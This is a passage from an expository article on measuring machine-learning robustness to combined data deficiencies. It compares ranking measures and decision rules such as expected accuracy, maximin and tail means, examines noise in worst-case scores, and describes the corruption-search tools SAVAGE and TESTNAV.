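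In further tests, either the sound or the picture was removed completely and the other was corrupted. Corrupting the sound lowered XDVioDet's score by an average of 12.4 points when the picture was intact and 24.0 points when there was no picture, so a good picture seems to make up for much of the damage to the sound.

Losing the sound barely increases the damage from corrupted pictures, which lower the score by 12.8 points with the sound intact and 14.0 points without it. The combined loss is therefore close to the sum of the separate losses, and for three of the eight visual corruptions it was smaller. XDVioDet relies mainly on the picture, and losing the sound lowers its score by only about 9 points. Corrupted sound lowers its score more than no sound does, which suggests that bad sound pushes it toward wrong predictions.

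The same study has a "mixed corruptions" test, which spreads the different corruptions over the test set but apparently doesn't combine several in one video, as a compound test would. XDVioDet scored 71.45% with mixed visual corruptions, higher than its average of 65.61% over the eight visual corruptions tested separately.

### Unfamiliar combinations

A model can also fail on a combination of deficiencies because its training data did not include that combination. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained classifiers on images of handwritten characters, everyday objects or faces. Each training image was either clean or had one of six corruptions, including blur, noise, inverted colours and a quarter turn. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 160 sequences of two to six corruptions.

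Accuracy on single corruptions was close to that of a model trained and tested on clean images. It was lower on pairs but still far above chance, and with five or six corruptions it was rarely above chance. Each corruption alone barely reduced accuracy, so combinations should also barely reduce it if the separate effects simply add or multiply. Nearly all the loss on combinations is therefore due to interaction between the corruptions, whichever of the two rules is used.

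But much of the damage may be due to the models' unfamiliarity with combined corruptions. Some of the pairs consist only of corruptions that can be undone exactly, such as inverted colours and a quarter turn, so the images keep all their original information. Models trained with either of the two standard methods were still less accurate on every pair, including these, than on clean images. Training on single corruptions had evidently not prepared them to handle two at once.

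A third method worked better in almost every case. It used a separate network module to undo each corruption and applied the relevant modules in turn. However, it requires knowing which corruptions are present, and its results varied considerably between runs. The main results for each dataset come from a single run, which Mason and colleagues chose from three as the "most pedagogical".

Unfamiliarity can't explain the GCN's losses on Cora in the same way, because Wang and colleagues trained a new GCN on every combination. It could explain some of XDVioDet's losses, since that system was trained only on clean videos. A company that expects its data to lack both links and features should check whether a published interaction comes from models trained on that combination. If not, training on it might remove part of the damage.

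## Do the measures rank models the same way, and which should decide?

A score can badly overstate accuracy and still be useful for choosing between models, as long as it overstates every model's accuracy by about the same amount. The GCN's published mean on Cora is nearly 24 points above its mean over the whole grid. If the other methods' published means were too high by the same amount, they would still rank the methods correctly.

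They aren't inflated equally. Wang and colleagues compared the GCN with 13 alternatives, and their table gives each method's average at each total severity. Each total covers a known number of conditions, for example three at 0.90 and six at 1.40. A method's mean over the grid is the mean of these averages, weighted by the number of conditions at each total.

The table below ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 14. The last two columns leave out the most damaged condition. Leaving it out could change a mean by less than one point.

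| Method | Clean | "Avg Acc" | "Worst Acc" | "Norm-AUC" | Grid mean | Grid mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen embeddings | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 77.3 |
| Mistral embeddings | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 77.2 |
| LLM4NG | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 71.1 |
| TAPE | 11 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 67.1 |
| TA_E | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 65.4 |
| ACM-GNN | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60.2 |
| GCN | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 59.1 |
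| DropMessage | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 58.0 |
| Feature Propagation | 2= | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 57.8 |
| Neighbor Mean | 2= | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 56.7 |
| GRCN | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 56.6 |
| DropEdge | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 54.3 |
| RS-GNN | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 51.0 |
| DGI | 13 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 48.4 |

The published mean and the area rank the models in the same order, except that TAPE and DropEdge swap places. The rank correlation with the grid mean is 0.36 for clean accuracy, 0.72 for the area, 0.75 for the published mean and 0.84 for the published "worst" score. The "worst" score probably correlates best because it uses only the strongest level of each deficiency, which is the closest a single-deficiency test comes to compound damage.

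### TAPE against the GCN and ACM-GNN

TAPE uses a language model to explain how each paper should be classified and turns the explanations into extra features. The plain GCN scores higher than TAPE on clean accuracy (87.98% to 84.49%), the published mean (82.58% to 81.48%) and the area (0.833 to 0.819). TAPE is ahead only on the "worst" score, by 77.16% to 75.59%.

That lead is too small to rely on. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different graph network, GraphSAGE, TAPE again did worse on the other three scores and better on "worst", by less than a point. With a third network, GAT, it did worse on all four. TAPE's lead over the GCN is much clearer on the grid mean, at eight points.

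The comparison with ACM-GNN is more troubling, because ACM-GNN beats TAPE on all four published scores, yet TAPE is more accurate at every total severity from 1.90 to 3.03. ACM-GNN changes how a graph network combines information from neighbouring papers, so that it copes better when few links join papers of the same type. It leads TAPE by 88.54% to 84.49% on clean data and by smaller margins on the other three scores, including "worst" (78.52% to 77.16%). But at a total severity of 2.46, where only 20% of the papers have labels and 90% of two other kinds of data are missing, ACM-GNN averages 35.23% and TAPE 51.54%.

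The choice of measure also affects one of the study's main conclusions. TAPE, its variant TA_E and LLM4NG, which writes extra labelled papers, all use a language model to add information to the graph. Wang and colleagues conclude from the published scores that such methods show "no clear robustness advantage over conventional GNN baselines". On the grid mean, all three beat the nine conventional methods by at least five points. Wang and colleagues later note that these methods pull ahead as severity rises. Their earlier conclusion is fair for one deficiency at a time but doesn't extend to compound deficiencies.

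### The proposed method

RoGRAD has the highest clean accuracy on Cora (89.39%), the highest published mean (85.68%) and the highest area (0.86). Its "worst" score of 80.88% is more than two points above ACM-GNN's, but below those of the Mistral and Qwen embeddings (81.72% and 81.24%).

Wang and colleagues left the embeddings out of their comparisons with RoGRAD "for fairness", because these replace the features that the other methods start from. This is reasonable for testing whether RoGRAD's refinements help, but a user choosing a system has no reason to exclude the embeddings.

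The embeddings are well ahead under heavy compound damage:

| Method | Clean | Total 2.46 | Total 2.70 | Mean of the 76 conditions up to 2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoGRAD | 89.39% | 63.69% | 53.33% | 74.8% |
| LLM4NG | 88.06% | 59.46% | 49.26% | 72.0% |
| Mistral embeddings | 87.87% | 66.41% | 74.81% | 77.7% |
| Qwen embeddings | 87.69% | 69.55% | 71.11% | 77.8% |

Of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare with RoGRAD, TA_E comes closest to it at 2.70, with 51.85%. If each score comes from five runs on 54 test papers, RoGRAD got 144 predictions right and TA_E got 140.

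Wang and colleagues report RoGRAD's advantage as a percentage of the other method's accuracy, which can make it look very large when that method does little better than guessing. At 2.70, RoGRAD's accuracy is 125% higher than ACM-GNN's and 3% higher than TA_E's.

The compound results may also come from only one dataset. The table of total severities has columns labelled PubMed and Arxiv, where RoGRAD's clean accuracies are 90.17% and 90.39%. These match its clean scores on Cora with GAT and GraphSAGE, whereas its clean scores on PubMed and Arxiv with a GCN are 96.29% and 86.79%. The columns are probably mislabelled, in which case the study has no published compound results for PubMed or Arxiv.

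### A small loss is not a high score

RS-GNN, which adds links to the graph and gives less weight to doubtful ones, ranks last on clean accuracy, the published mean and the area. But it has the best retention ratio, 1.03, while no other method gets above 0.97.

RS-GNN's accuracy is only 63.59% on clean data, but rises to 78.56% when the share of labelled papers falls from 60% to 20%. Fewer labels shouldn't help a model this much, so the low clean score may reflect poor training settings more than the data. Dividing by 78.56% instead would lower RS-GNN's retention ratio to 0.83, the worst of the 14 methods. A retention ratio is therefore unreliable if the clean score is unreliable.

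A well-trained model can also look more robust than it is if its score on clean data is low. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) present a model that adds up simple rules, such as whether a patient's bilirubin is above a cutoff. They trained it and seven alternatives on clean tables, then blanked out 25% or 50% of the test entries. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

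FlagGAM lost the least of the eight models. These are averages over three datasets, which cover heart disease, income and bank marketing:

| Model | Clean | Half the entries missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlagGAM | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.039 |
| FlagGAM's rules with a random forest | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.830 | 0.056 |

XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, had a larger drop in score but still scored slightly higher. Feeding FlagGAM's rules into a random forest, another tree method, gave a higher score than plain FlagGAM on every dataset, whether the data had missing values or noise. Zhao and Welsch acknowledge that the smallest drop need not mean the highest score, and they report both.

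The size of the loss is still some guide to how models would compare under worse damage. XGBoost's lead over FlagGAM shrinks from 0.021 on clean data to about 0.013 with a quarter of the entries missing and 0.005 with half missing. If that trend continued, FlagGAM would overtake XGBoost with around 65% missing. A user would need to test this, since the trend might not stay linear.

### Missing sensors and blurred video

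Rankings also change in tests with other kinds of data. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested the models in settings absent from training. For example, a model might learn to recognise actions such as running and eating from videos of people and animals, then have to recognise them in cartoons.

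SimMMDG ranked second of the nine methods on clean videos and seventh on blurred ones. It came first or second on clean videos with each of three random seeds, so its high rank there wasn't luck. It lost 12.8 points on blurred videos, more than any other method. Other changes of rank are less informative, because the methods in fourth to eighth place on clean videos are only about a point apart. Dong and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps of that size.

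Their tests on electric motors show a sharper conflict. The models learned to identify six states of a motor, such as healthy or with a faulty bearing, from vibration and sound. They were trained at one motor speed and tested at another, with complete data, with one sensor missing, or with random noise added. Three methods each lead on a different measure:

| Method | Complete data | No vibration | No sound | Added noise | Mean | Minimum |
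|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCD | **63.33%** | 53.08% | 16.16% | 17.16% | 37.4% | 16.16% |
| RNA-Net | 56.08% | 16.08% | 67.58% | 23.25% | **40.7%** | 16.08% |
| CMRF | 49.50% | 33.00% | 43.58% | 21.92% | 37.0% | **21.92%** |

Guessing at random among six states would be right about 17% of the time. CMRF's worst-case accuracy is the highest, but it is only about five percentage points above that. A factory that chose CMRF for its worst-case accuracy would give up almost 14 points on complete data.

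The factory would do better to choose based on which sensor is more likely to fail. MBCD beats RNA-Net by 37 points without vibration data but loses by 51 without sound. If only sensor failures matter, MBCD is the better choice when the vibration sensor fails more than 1.4 times as often as the microphone.

A similar conflict exists for graphs whose nodes carry text. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* covers ten datasets and finds a trade-off between models' robustness to damaged text and their robustness to damaged links. It tests deliberate attacks, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller for accidental defects.

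### Weighting by how often damage occurs

If a user knows how often each condition occurs and all errors are equally serious, the natural choice is the model with the highest *expected accuracy*, the share of predictions it will get right in the long run. This is the weighted mean $\sum_c w_c a_c$, where $a_c$ is the model's accuracy under condition $c$ and $w_c$ is that condition's frequency.

Users rarely know these frequencies exactly, but they may not need to. Suppose a user is choosing between ACM-GNN and TAPE, and meets only clean data and heavily damaged data like that at a total of 2.46. If a share $p$ of cases is damaged, the two methods have the same expected accuracy when

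$$(1-p)\times 88.54 + p\times 35.23 = (1-p)\times 84.49 + p\times 51.54.$$

ACM-GNN is 4.05 points better on clean data, and TAPE is 16.31 points better on damaged data, so

$$p^* = \frac{4.05}{4.05 + 16.31} \approx 0.20.$$

ACM-GNN is the better choice if fewer than about 20% of cases are heavily damaged, and TAPE is better if more are. A user who is confident that the share is around 5% or around 40% can choose between them without a more precise estimate.

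The break-even share of heavily damaged cases depends on what counts as "heavily damaged". When 90% of the papers, links and features are missing but the labels are intact, TAPE leads by 26.48 points and the break-even share falls to 13%. When one kind of data is 50% missing and another is 90% missing (a total of 1.40), TAPE leads by only 3.28 points and the break-even share is 55%.

Which model is better also depends on whether the deficiencies occur together. Suppose each of the four deficiencies affects the same share of datasets, and its two damaged levels are equally common. If all four always occur together, TAPE's expected accuracy overtakes ACM-GNN's once that share reaches about 21%. If they occur independently, the share has to reach about 32%, because most damaged datasets then have only one or two deficiencies. If each occurs independently in 10% of datasets, ACM-GNN's expected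 accuracy is 85.6% and TAPE's is 82.5%. The published ranking is therefore right for a user with mostly sound data, even though the grid mean reverses it.

Some errors may also do more harm than others. If a mistake on damaged data does twice as much harm as one on clean data, TAPE's advantage on damaged data counts double and the break-even point falls from 20% to 11%. However, TAPE's accuracy of 51.54% on damaged data may be no more usable than ACM-GNN's 35.23%. If staff notice the damage and classify those papers by hand, only accuracy on clean data matters, and ACM-GNN is the better choice.

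### Preparing for the worst

*Maximin*, a rule due to the mathematician Abraham Wald, needs no frequencies at all. The user finds each model's lowest accuracy and picks the model for which it is highest:

$$\max_f \min_c a_c(f),$$

where $a_c(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ in condition $c$. In the two-condition example, this means choosing TAPE, however rare the damage is.

The usual objection to maximin is that one implausible condition can decide which model is chosen. This happens on Cora with ACM-GNN and the plain GCN. ACM-GNN is more accurate at 21 of the 29 totals up to 3.03 and has a slightly higher grid mean. But with 90% of the papers, links and features missing and labels for 40% of the papers, its accuracy is 22.22%, while the GCN's lowest accuracy anywhere in the grid is 27.41%. A user who followed maximin would therefore have to choose the GCN. Few organisations would run a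 classifier on such data, and both models do worse there than always guessing the largest subject area.

*Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) similarly criticizes minima over test examples because removing the single worst example would probably change the result. It adds that a mean also depends on how researchers draw the examples. The minimum isn't always so sensitive to a single condition. Removing the GCN's worst condition raises its minimum only from 27.41% to 29.63%, and removing all 27 conditions with 90% of the papers missing raises it only to 33.48%. The low minimum is therefore a fair warning that the GCN fails over a whole region of the grid, but it is a poor reason to prefer one model to another.

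The best argument for worst-case scores is that users with a good worst-case guarantee don't have to work out which inputs matter to them. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) makes this argument about algorithms, which computer scientists often judge by their slowest possible run. Such a guarantee is especially valuable for general-purpose tools, whose makers can't know how people will use them.

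But a guaranteed minimum is useful only if it is high enough. If a classifier were at least 80% accurate in every plausible condition, a hospital that needed 80% could use it without knowing how often its records were incomplete. With a minimum of 22% or 27%, the user still needs to know how likely the bad conditions are. Maximin therefore works best if users first decide which conditions are plausible and then compare minima over those alone. They should decide before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could drop the conditions in which their favourite model does badly.

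### Between the mean and the minimum

Several rules fall between these two. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of a model's best and worst results:

$$H(f) = \lambda \max_c a_c(f) + (1-\lambda)\min_c a_c(f).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the user's optimism, from 0 for maximin to 1 for someone who considers only the best case. With just two conditions, this is the same calculation as expected accuracy, so TAPE wins if the weight on the worst case exceeds 20%. But the weight now reflects the user's attitude, so nobody can check it against data. With more conditions, Hurwicz's rule also leaves out every result between the best and the worst, so a model that fails in half the grid could tie with one that fails in a single corner.

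The conditional value at risk, or tail mean, does use frequencies. If a share $p$ of cases is damaged and the user averages over the worst share $\beta \ge p$, damaged cases make up $p/\beta$ of that average. Averaging over the worst fifth therefore gives them five times the weight they have in the average over all cases.

A low quantile instead ignores a small share of the worst cases. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to training in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They train image classifiers to withstand most small changes to an image rather than all, because training against the worst change can lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that worst-case training can need arbitrarily more data than ordinary training, while training against most changes needs no more.

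The rules disagree even in the simple example. Suppose 10% of cases are heavily damaged:

| Rule | ACM-GNN | TAPE | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy after setting aside the worst tenth | 88.5% | 84.5% | ACM-GNN |
| Expected accuracy | 83.2% | 81.2% | ACM-GNN |
| Mean of the worst half | 77.9% | 77.9% | Tie |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 61.9% | 68.0% | TAPE |
| Hurwicz's rule with equal weights | 61.9% | 68.0% | TAPE |
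| Maximin | 35.2% | 51.5% | TAPE |

Setting aside the worst tenth of cases here removes all the damaged ones. This does little harm if the damage consists of tiny, interchangeable changes to an image, but it is much riskier if the damage is a recognisable compound deficiency, such as missing links and missing profiles, which may affect the same users every time.

Another compromise raises each error rate to a power $q$ before averaging, then takes the $q$-th root:

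$$\Big(\sum_c w_c\,(1-a_c)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the ordinary mean error, and as $q$ grows it approaches the error in the worst condition. In the same example, ACM-GNN has the lower mean error, but at $q=2$ TAPE already does better, with 21.2% against 23.2% for ACM-GNN. The drawback is that few users could say what value of $q$ suits them.

### Which score should decide?

Expected accuracy is the best default, provided that it includes compound conditions and uses weights the user can defend. It estimates how accurate the model will be in use, and the break-even calculation shows how precisely the user needs to know the weights. A tail mean is the better guide when an occasional collapse would do harm out of proportion to its frequency, for example if a hospital could recover from scattered errors but not from a week of bad diagnoses. Maximin makes sense when someone may be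 deliberately choosing how the data are damaged, or when the user has no idea how common the plausible conditions are. The retention ratio should not decide between models, because users depend on the predictions themselves.

Whichever rule they follow, users should first compare all the available methods. TAPE is a poor choice in the example above because LLM4NG is more accurate on both the clean and the heavily damaged data, and RoGRAD is more accurate still on both. Among all 15 methods, RoGRAD has the highest expected accuracy if fewer than about 22% of cases are damaged at a total of 2.46. If more are damaged, the Qwen embeddings have the highest expected accuracy.

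With the harsher damage at 2.70, the threshold for switching to the Mistral embeddings is only 7%. Both thresholds depend on RoGRAD's lead of about 1.5 points on clean data, which is no larger than the spread between repeated runs of the GCN. Halving that lead would roughly halve the 7%, so a user who expects even occasional damage of this kind has good reason to prefer the embeddings.

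## How close is a measured worst case to the true one?

A worst-condition score is the lowest of many noisy measurements, taken over a list of conditions chosen in advance. It can be higher than the true worst case because the list may leave out conditions in which the model does even worse. It can also be too low, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance.

Let $a_c$ be a model's true accuracy in condition $c$, meaning its average over all the random choices of deleted entries, test examples and starting weights. Let $\hat a_c$ be the measured accuracy, $G$ the test grid, and $\Omega$ the set of all conditions a user might meet. Then

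$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{c\in G}\hat a_c\Big]\;\le\;\min_{c\in G}a_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in\Omega}a_c.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the lowest measured score can't exceed the measured score of the truly worst condition in the grid, and that score is right on average. The right-hand inequality holds because the grid covers only part of $\Omega$. The two errors might cancel, but this can't be relied on.

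### How far bad luck lowers the minimum

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in all 81 conditions of a grid, and each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. The lowest of the 81 scores will then average about 53%. A model with no weak spot at all would appear to have one. The gap grows with the number of conditions and shrinks in proportion to the standard error:

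| Conditions, all with a true accuracy of 60% | Expected minimum, standard error 3 points | Expected minimum, standard error 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 56% | 58% |
| 81 | 53% | 56% |
| 243 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,296 | 50% | 55% |

The measured worst case tends to fall furthest below the true one when all conditions are equally hard. If one condition is far worse than the rest, it will have the lowest measured accuracy despite chance variation, and that measurement is as likely to be too high as too low.

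The same thing happens with groups of people or images. Expected worst-group accuracy drops as the number of groups grows, especially with few examples per group, according to *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of photographs repainted in many artistic styles. The worst group's identity is even less stable than its score. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares four groups by how often a model's set of candidate answers includes the right one. With a separate threshold for each group, the group that most often came last did so in only 30 to 41% of evaluations, where 25% would mean that all four came last equally often. The paper therefore reports the worst score but not which group has it.

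### What survives the noise in the GCN grid

The noise on Cora is greatest where the scores are lowest. With 90% of the papers removed, the test set probably has only 54, judging by Wang and colleagues' description. For a true accuracy of 27%, one run on 54 papers has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27\times 0.73}{54}}\approx 6.0 \text{ points}.$$

The published spreads at this level of removal range from 1.89 to 10.18 points, with a typical value of 5.9. Wang and colleagues don't state which statistic the spreads are or how many runs they are based on. If they are standard deviations over five runs, most of the differences between them mean little, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is very imprecise. With a true standard deviation of 6 points, 95% of such estimates would fall between about 2 and 10. The condition with a spread of 10.18 may therefore be no less stable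 than its neighbours.

Under the same assumption, we can calculate how far apart two scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fourth column below gives this gap for a single comparison that someone planned before seeing the results. The last column gives it for a reader who searches all 3,240 pairs of conditions for interesting differences. It uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons.

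| Papers removed | Typical spread between runs | Standard error of a five-run mean | Gap needed, one planned comparison | Gap needed, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 5.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 points | 16.2 points |

The main findings pass easily. On the full graph, cutting 90% of the same-area links lowers accuracy by 17.7 points, and the interaction between links and features is about 15 times its standard error. With 90% of the papers removed, losing 90% of the features lowers accuracy by 21.5 points and losing two thirds of the labels lowers it by 19.3. Both drops exceed even the stricter threshold.

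The grid has 216 single-step increases in severity, and accuracy rises in seven of them. For example, with half the papers, 90% of the links and half the features missing, the GCN scores 50.67% with labels for 60% of the papers and 54.07% with labels for 40%. None of the seven rises reaches the threshold for a single planned comparison, so there is no good reason to think that extra damage ever helped the GCN.

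The order of the worst conditions is also uncertain. The lowest score, 27.41%, is 74 correct predictions out of 270, and the next lowest, 29.63%, is 80. The eight lowest scores with 90% of the papers missing range from 27.41% to 34.81%. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if all eight conditions had a true accuracy of 31.6%, and it would then have lowered the minimum by about four points. If the measured differences between conditions are all real, chance would be expected to lower the minimum by only about one point.

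One reason to favour the smaller figure is that the lowest score belongs to the condition with every deficiency at full strength, which almost anyone would have predicted to be the worst. Choosing a condition in advance introduces no bias, so 27.41% is a fair estimate for that condition, give or take about five percentage points.

### Measuring the worst condition better

The simplest remedy is to run more seeds. With a spread of 5.9 points, 20 runs instead of five would halve the standard error to 1.3, and 35 runs would bring it down to 1. Training a GCN on 271 papers takes little compute, so this is feasible even for all 27 conditions at that level. But each run should use newly chosen deletions and test papers. If every run scores the same 54 papers, extra runs average out the variation from training but not the variation from the choice of test papers.

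Researchers should compare two models on the same damaged data. Some random deletions are harsher than others for both models, so much of this luck cancels in the difference. Suppose that, out of 270 test papers, model A alone is right on 24 and model B alone is right on 12. A leads by 4.4 points. Only these 36 papers affect the lead, and its standard error is about 2.2 points. If the models had been tested on different papers, with accuracies of around 40%, the standard error would have been 4.2 points, and the lead would have been indistinguishable from luck.

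The next step is to give **confidence intervals that hold for all conditions at once**. For an accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ examples, the *Wilson interval* is

$$\frac{\hat a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence in a single interval. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across many subgroups, uses this interval for accuracy. If the GCN's 270 predictions in its worst condition count as independent, the interval runs from 22.4% to 33.0%.

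A Bonferroni correction for 81 conditions raises $z$ to about 3.42 and widens the interval to between 19.2% and 37.5%. With at least 95% confidence, all 81 intervals then contain their true values. If so, the grid's true minimum lies between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and for the GCN both come from this condition. Even 37.5% is 38 points below the published "Worst Acc" of 75.59%, so noise can't explain that gap.

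An ordinary confidence interval is too optimistic for a result chosen because it was extreme. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) shows this in simulations where subgroups were selected for a large estimated effect, whereas a measured worst case is selected for low accuracy. A standard 95% lower bound on the selected subgroup's effect held in only 86.6 to 91.8% of cases.

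A more direct remedy is to measure the apparent worst condition again with new seeds and new test data, and to discard the score that led to its selection. In the example with 81 equally good conditions, the lowest score averages 53% in the first round, but the same condition averages 60% in the second. The new score may still be too high, because the chosen condition may not be the truly worst one. On average, the first-round minimum is too low and the new score is, if anything, too high, so their averages bracket the grid's true minimum. On Cora, fresh data can only mean new deletions and new splits of the same 2,708 papers, so researchers would need another graph to learn about papers in general.

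Finally, researchers can report **a low quantile or a tail mean** alongside the minimum. In the same example, the ninth-lowest of the 81 scores averages about 56%, which is still too low but closer to the true value than 53%.

### Choosing the model with the best minimum

When we pick the model with the best worst-case score, luck can affect both which score is each model's worst and which model comes out best. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examine this for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. In one test, a model had to recognise toxic online comments, which were divided into eight groups by the identity they mention. Its accuracy in each group was the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, and its score was its accuracy in the worst group. The best of 36 prompts scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt.

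They then estimated how large a gain chance alone would produce. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments, used the same resamples for every prompt, and subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was really better than the starting one. The best of the 36 prompts still appeared to gain 2.7 points on average, so the 1.9-point improvement is no evidence of a better prompt. Across their three datasets, the best prompt's gain from chance was about three times as large in worst-group accuracy as in accuracy on the whole test.

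The minimum can also understate a real improvement. On toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The number of groups can also affect whether a gain is significant. When Marchenko and Somov divided the examples of a third dataset into ten random groups, none of the 17 previously significant gains remained significant, although the model's predictions were the same.

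Their remedies include tracking the group that was worst at the start, averaging over the worst quarter of groups, and checking whether a difference found in one half of the test data has the same sign in the other half. They also applied Holm's procedure, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. The same checks would suit a comparison of 14 graph methods over 81 conditions, but they require individual predictions, not just average scores.

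### SAVAGE: searching for harmful patterns

Better statistics can't correct for conditions that nobody tested. The Cora grid, for example, removes features only at random, but data can lose half their features in many other ways. A search program looks for the harmful ones instead of testing each condition on a list.

SAVAGE, a search tool from Zhu and colleagues, adds errors to a training table, runs the full data-cleaning and training process, and measures the model's performance on clean test data. The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, and a limit on how many rows to affect, such as 10%. The search has two nested stages.

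The outer stage uses a *beam search* to choose which variables determine where the errors fall. It begins with single variables, such as a person's age or type of work, and keeps the few that allow the most harm. It then adds one more variable to each, so that "work" might become "work and age" or "work and gender", and again keeps the few that allow the most harm. It stops when adding a variable no longer increases the harm or the sets reach a maximum size.

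For each set of variables, the inner stage searches for the most harmful specific pattern, including the range of ages affected and the probability of an error within that range. It uses an optimiser called the *tree-structured Parzen estimator*. After a few random trials, the optimiser divides the settings into more and less harmful ones and estimates a density for each group, $g(\theta)$ for the more harmful settings and $l(\theta)$ for the others. It next tries the setting $\theta$ with the highest ratio $g(\theta)/l(\theta)$, then uses the result to update both densities.

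One test used a table of 905 people, some with type 2 diabetes. The model's F1 was 0.95 with clean data and at least 0.86 with each of the five hand-made patterns of missing values in an earlier benchmark. SAVAGE concentrated the missing values among people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. F1 fell to 0.81 with a 10% budget, compared with 0.88 for the benchmark, and to 0.36 with a 30% budget, compared with 0.87. At the larger budget, someone relying on the hand-made patterns would have overestimated the worst-case F1 by about 0.5. Part of this difference arose because SAVAGE could make missingness depend on the diagnosis the model had to predict, which the hand-made patterns could not.

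Trying many random patterns is not much of a substitute. On census data about income, the worst of 100 entirely random corruptions left a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.85, whether the budget was 10, 30 or 50% of the rows. SAVAGE reduced it to 0.58, 0.46 and 0.42, the last two worse than guessing. Zhu and colleagues also replaced only the beam search with 100 random sets of variables and kept the optimiser. These are the lowest AUROCs each version found for eight ways of cleaning the data, with a 50% budget:

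| Cleaning method | Best of 100 random sets of variables | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with the column's mean | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Fill gaps with the column's median | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Predict gaps from other columns, repeatedly | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Fill gaps from similar rows (KNN) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Diffprep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

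Random sampling often misses the worst cases because the most harmful sets are rare. On a table of employees, Zhu and colleagues ran the optimiser on all 5,619 possible sets, and only 16 lowered AUROC by 0.24 or more. A random sample of 81 sets would miss all 16 about 79% of the time, and a 95% chance of including at least one would require about 960 sets. Their shortcut is to consider only patterns that depend on both the label and the damaged column itself. This left 1,769 sets, including all 16 of the worst.

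The search took less than 20 minutes on 30,000 mortgage applications, even for slow cleaning methods, because SAVAGE searched with a faster method and then adapted the result. For two of the slow methods, searching directly gave AUROCs within 0.01 of those from this shortcut.

SAVAGE looks for the pattern with the lowest *expected* performance, but to save time the optimiser scores each setting without averaging over repeated random draws. It also compares thousands of settings on the same test data, so the lowest score it finds is probably a little too low. Luck can't explain drops of 0.3 or 0.4, but small drops would be more reliable if the chosen pattern were scored again on separate test data. A more serious limit for compound deficiencies is that the search handles only one type of error in one column at a time, although the underlying framework can describe several errors at once.

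### TESTNAV: searching combinations under a budget

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, search combinations of damage directly. They apply four kinds of damage, at six levels each, to the inputs of models that are already trained, which gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ conditions. For photographs, the four kinds are speckle noise, glass blur, changed brightness and pixelation. They also test a model that recognises paraphrased questions and, on two sets of problems, a model that writes code.

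The most harmful condition often degrades an image so much that nobody would expect a correct answer. TESTNAV therefore searches for conditions that cause a large drop in performance while the input still resembles the original. It aims to find the *Pareto front*, the set of conditions for which no other condition does better on one of these two goals without doing worse on the other. A complete front always includes the grid's worst condition, because no other condition causes a larger drop. If several conditions tie for worst, the front includes the one that keeps the input closest to the original.

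The search imitates natural selection, with an algorithm called NSGA-II:

1. Test 110 random conditions for performance and resemblance.
2. Create new conditions by mixing the severities of good ones and changing some at random.
3. Test the new conditions and rank them together with the old ones, starting with those that no other condition beats on both goals.
4. Keep the best 110, preferring conditions unlike the others when ranks are equal, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

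To check the results, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 conditions for each dataset. The fronts contained between 12 and 30 conditions, depending on the dataset and the measure of resemblance. For the photographs, 18 of the 27 conditions on the front combined two or more kinds of damage under one measure, and 23 of 27 did under another. Testing each kind of damage alone would therefore have missed most of the conditions on these fronts.

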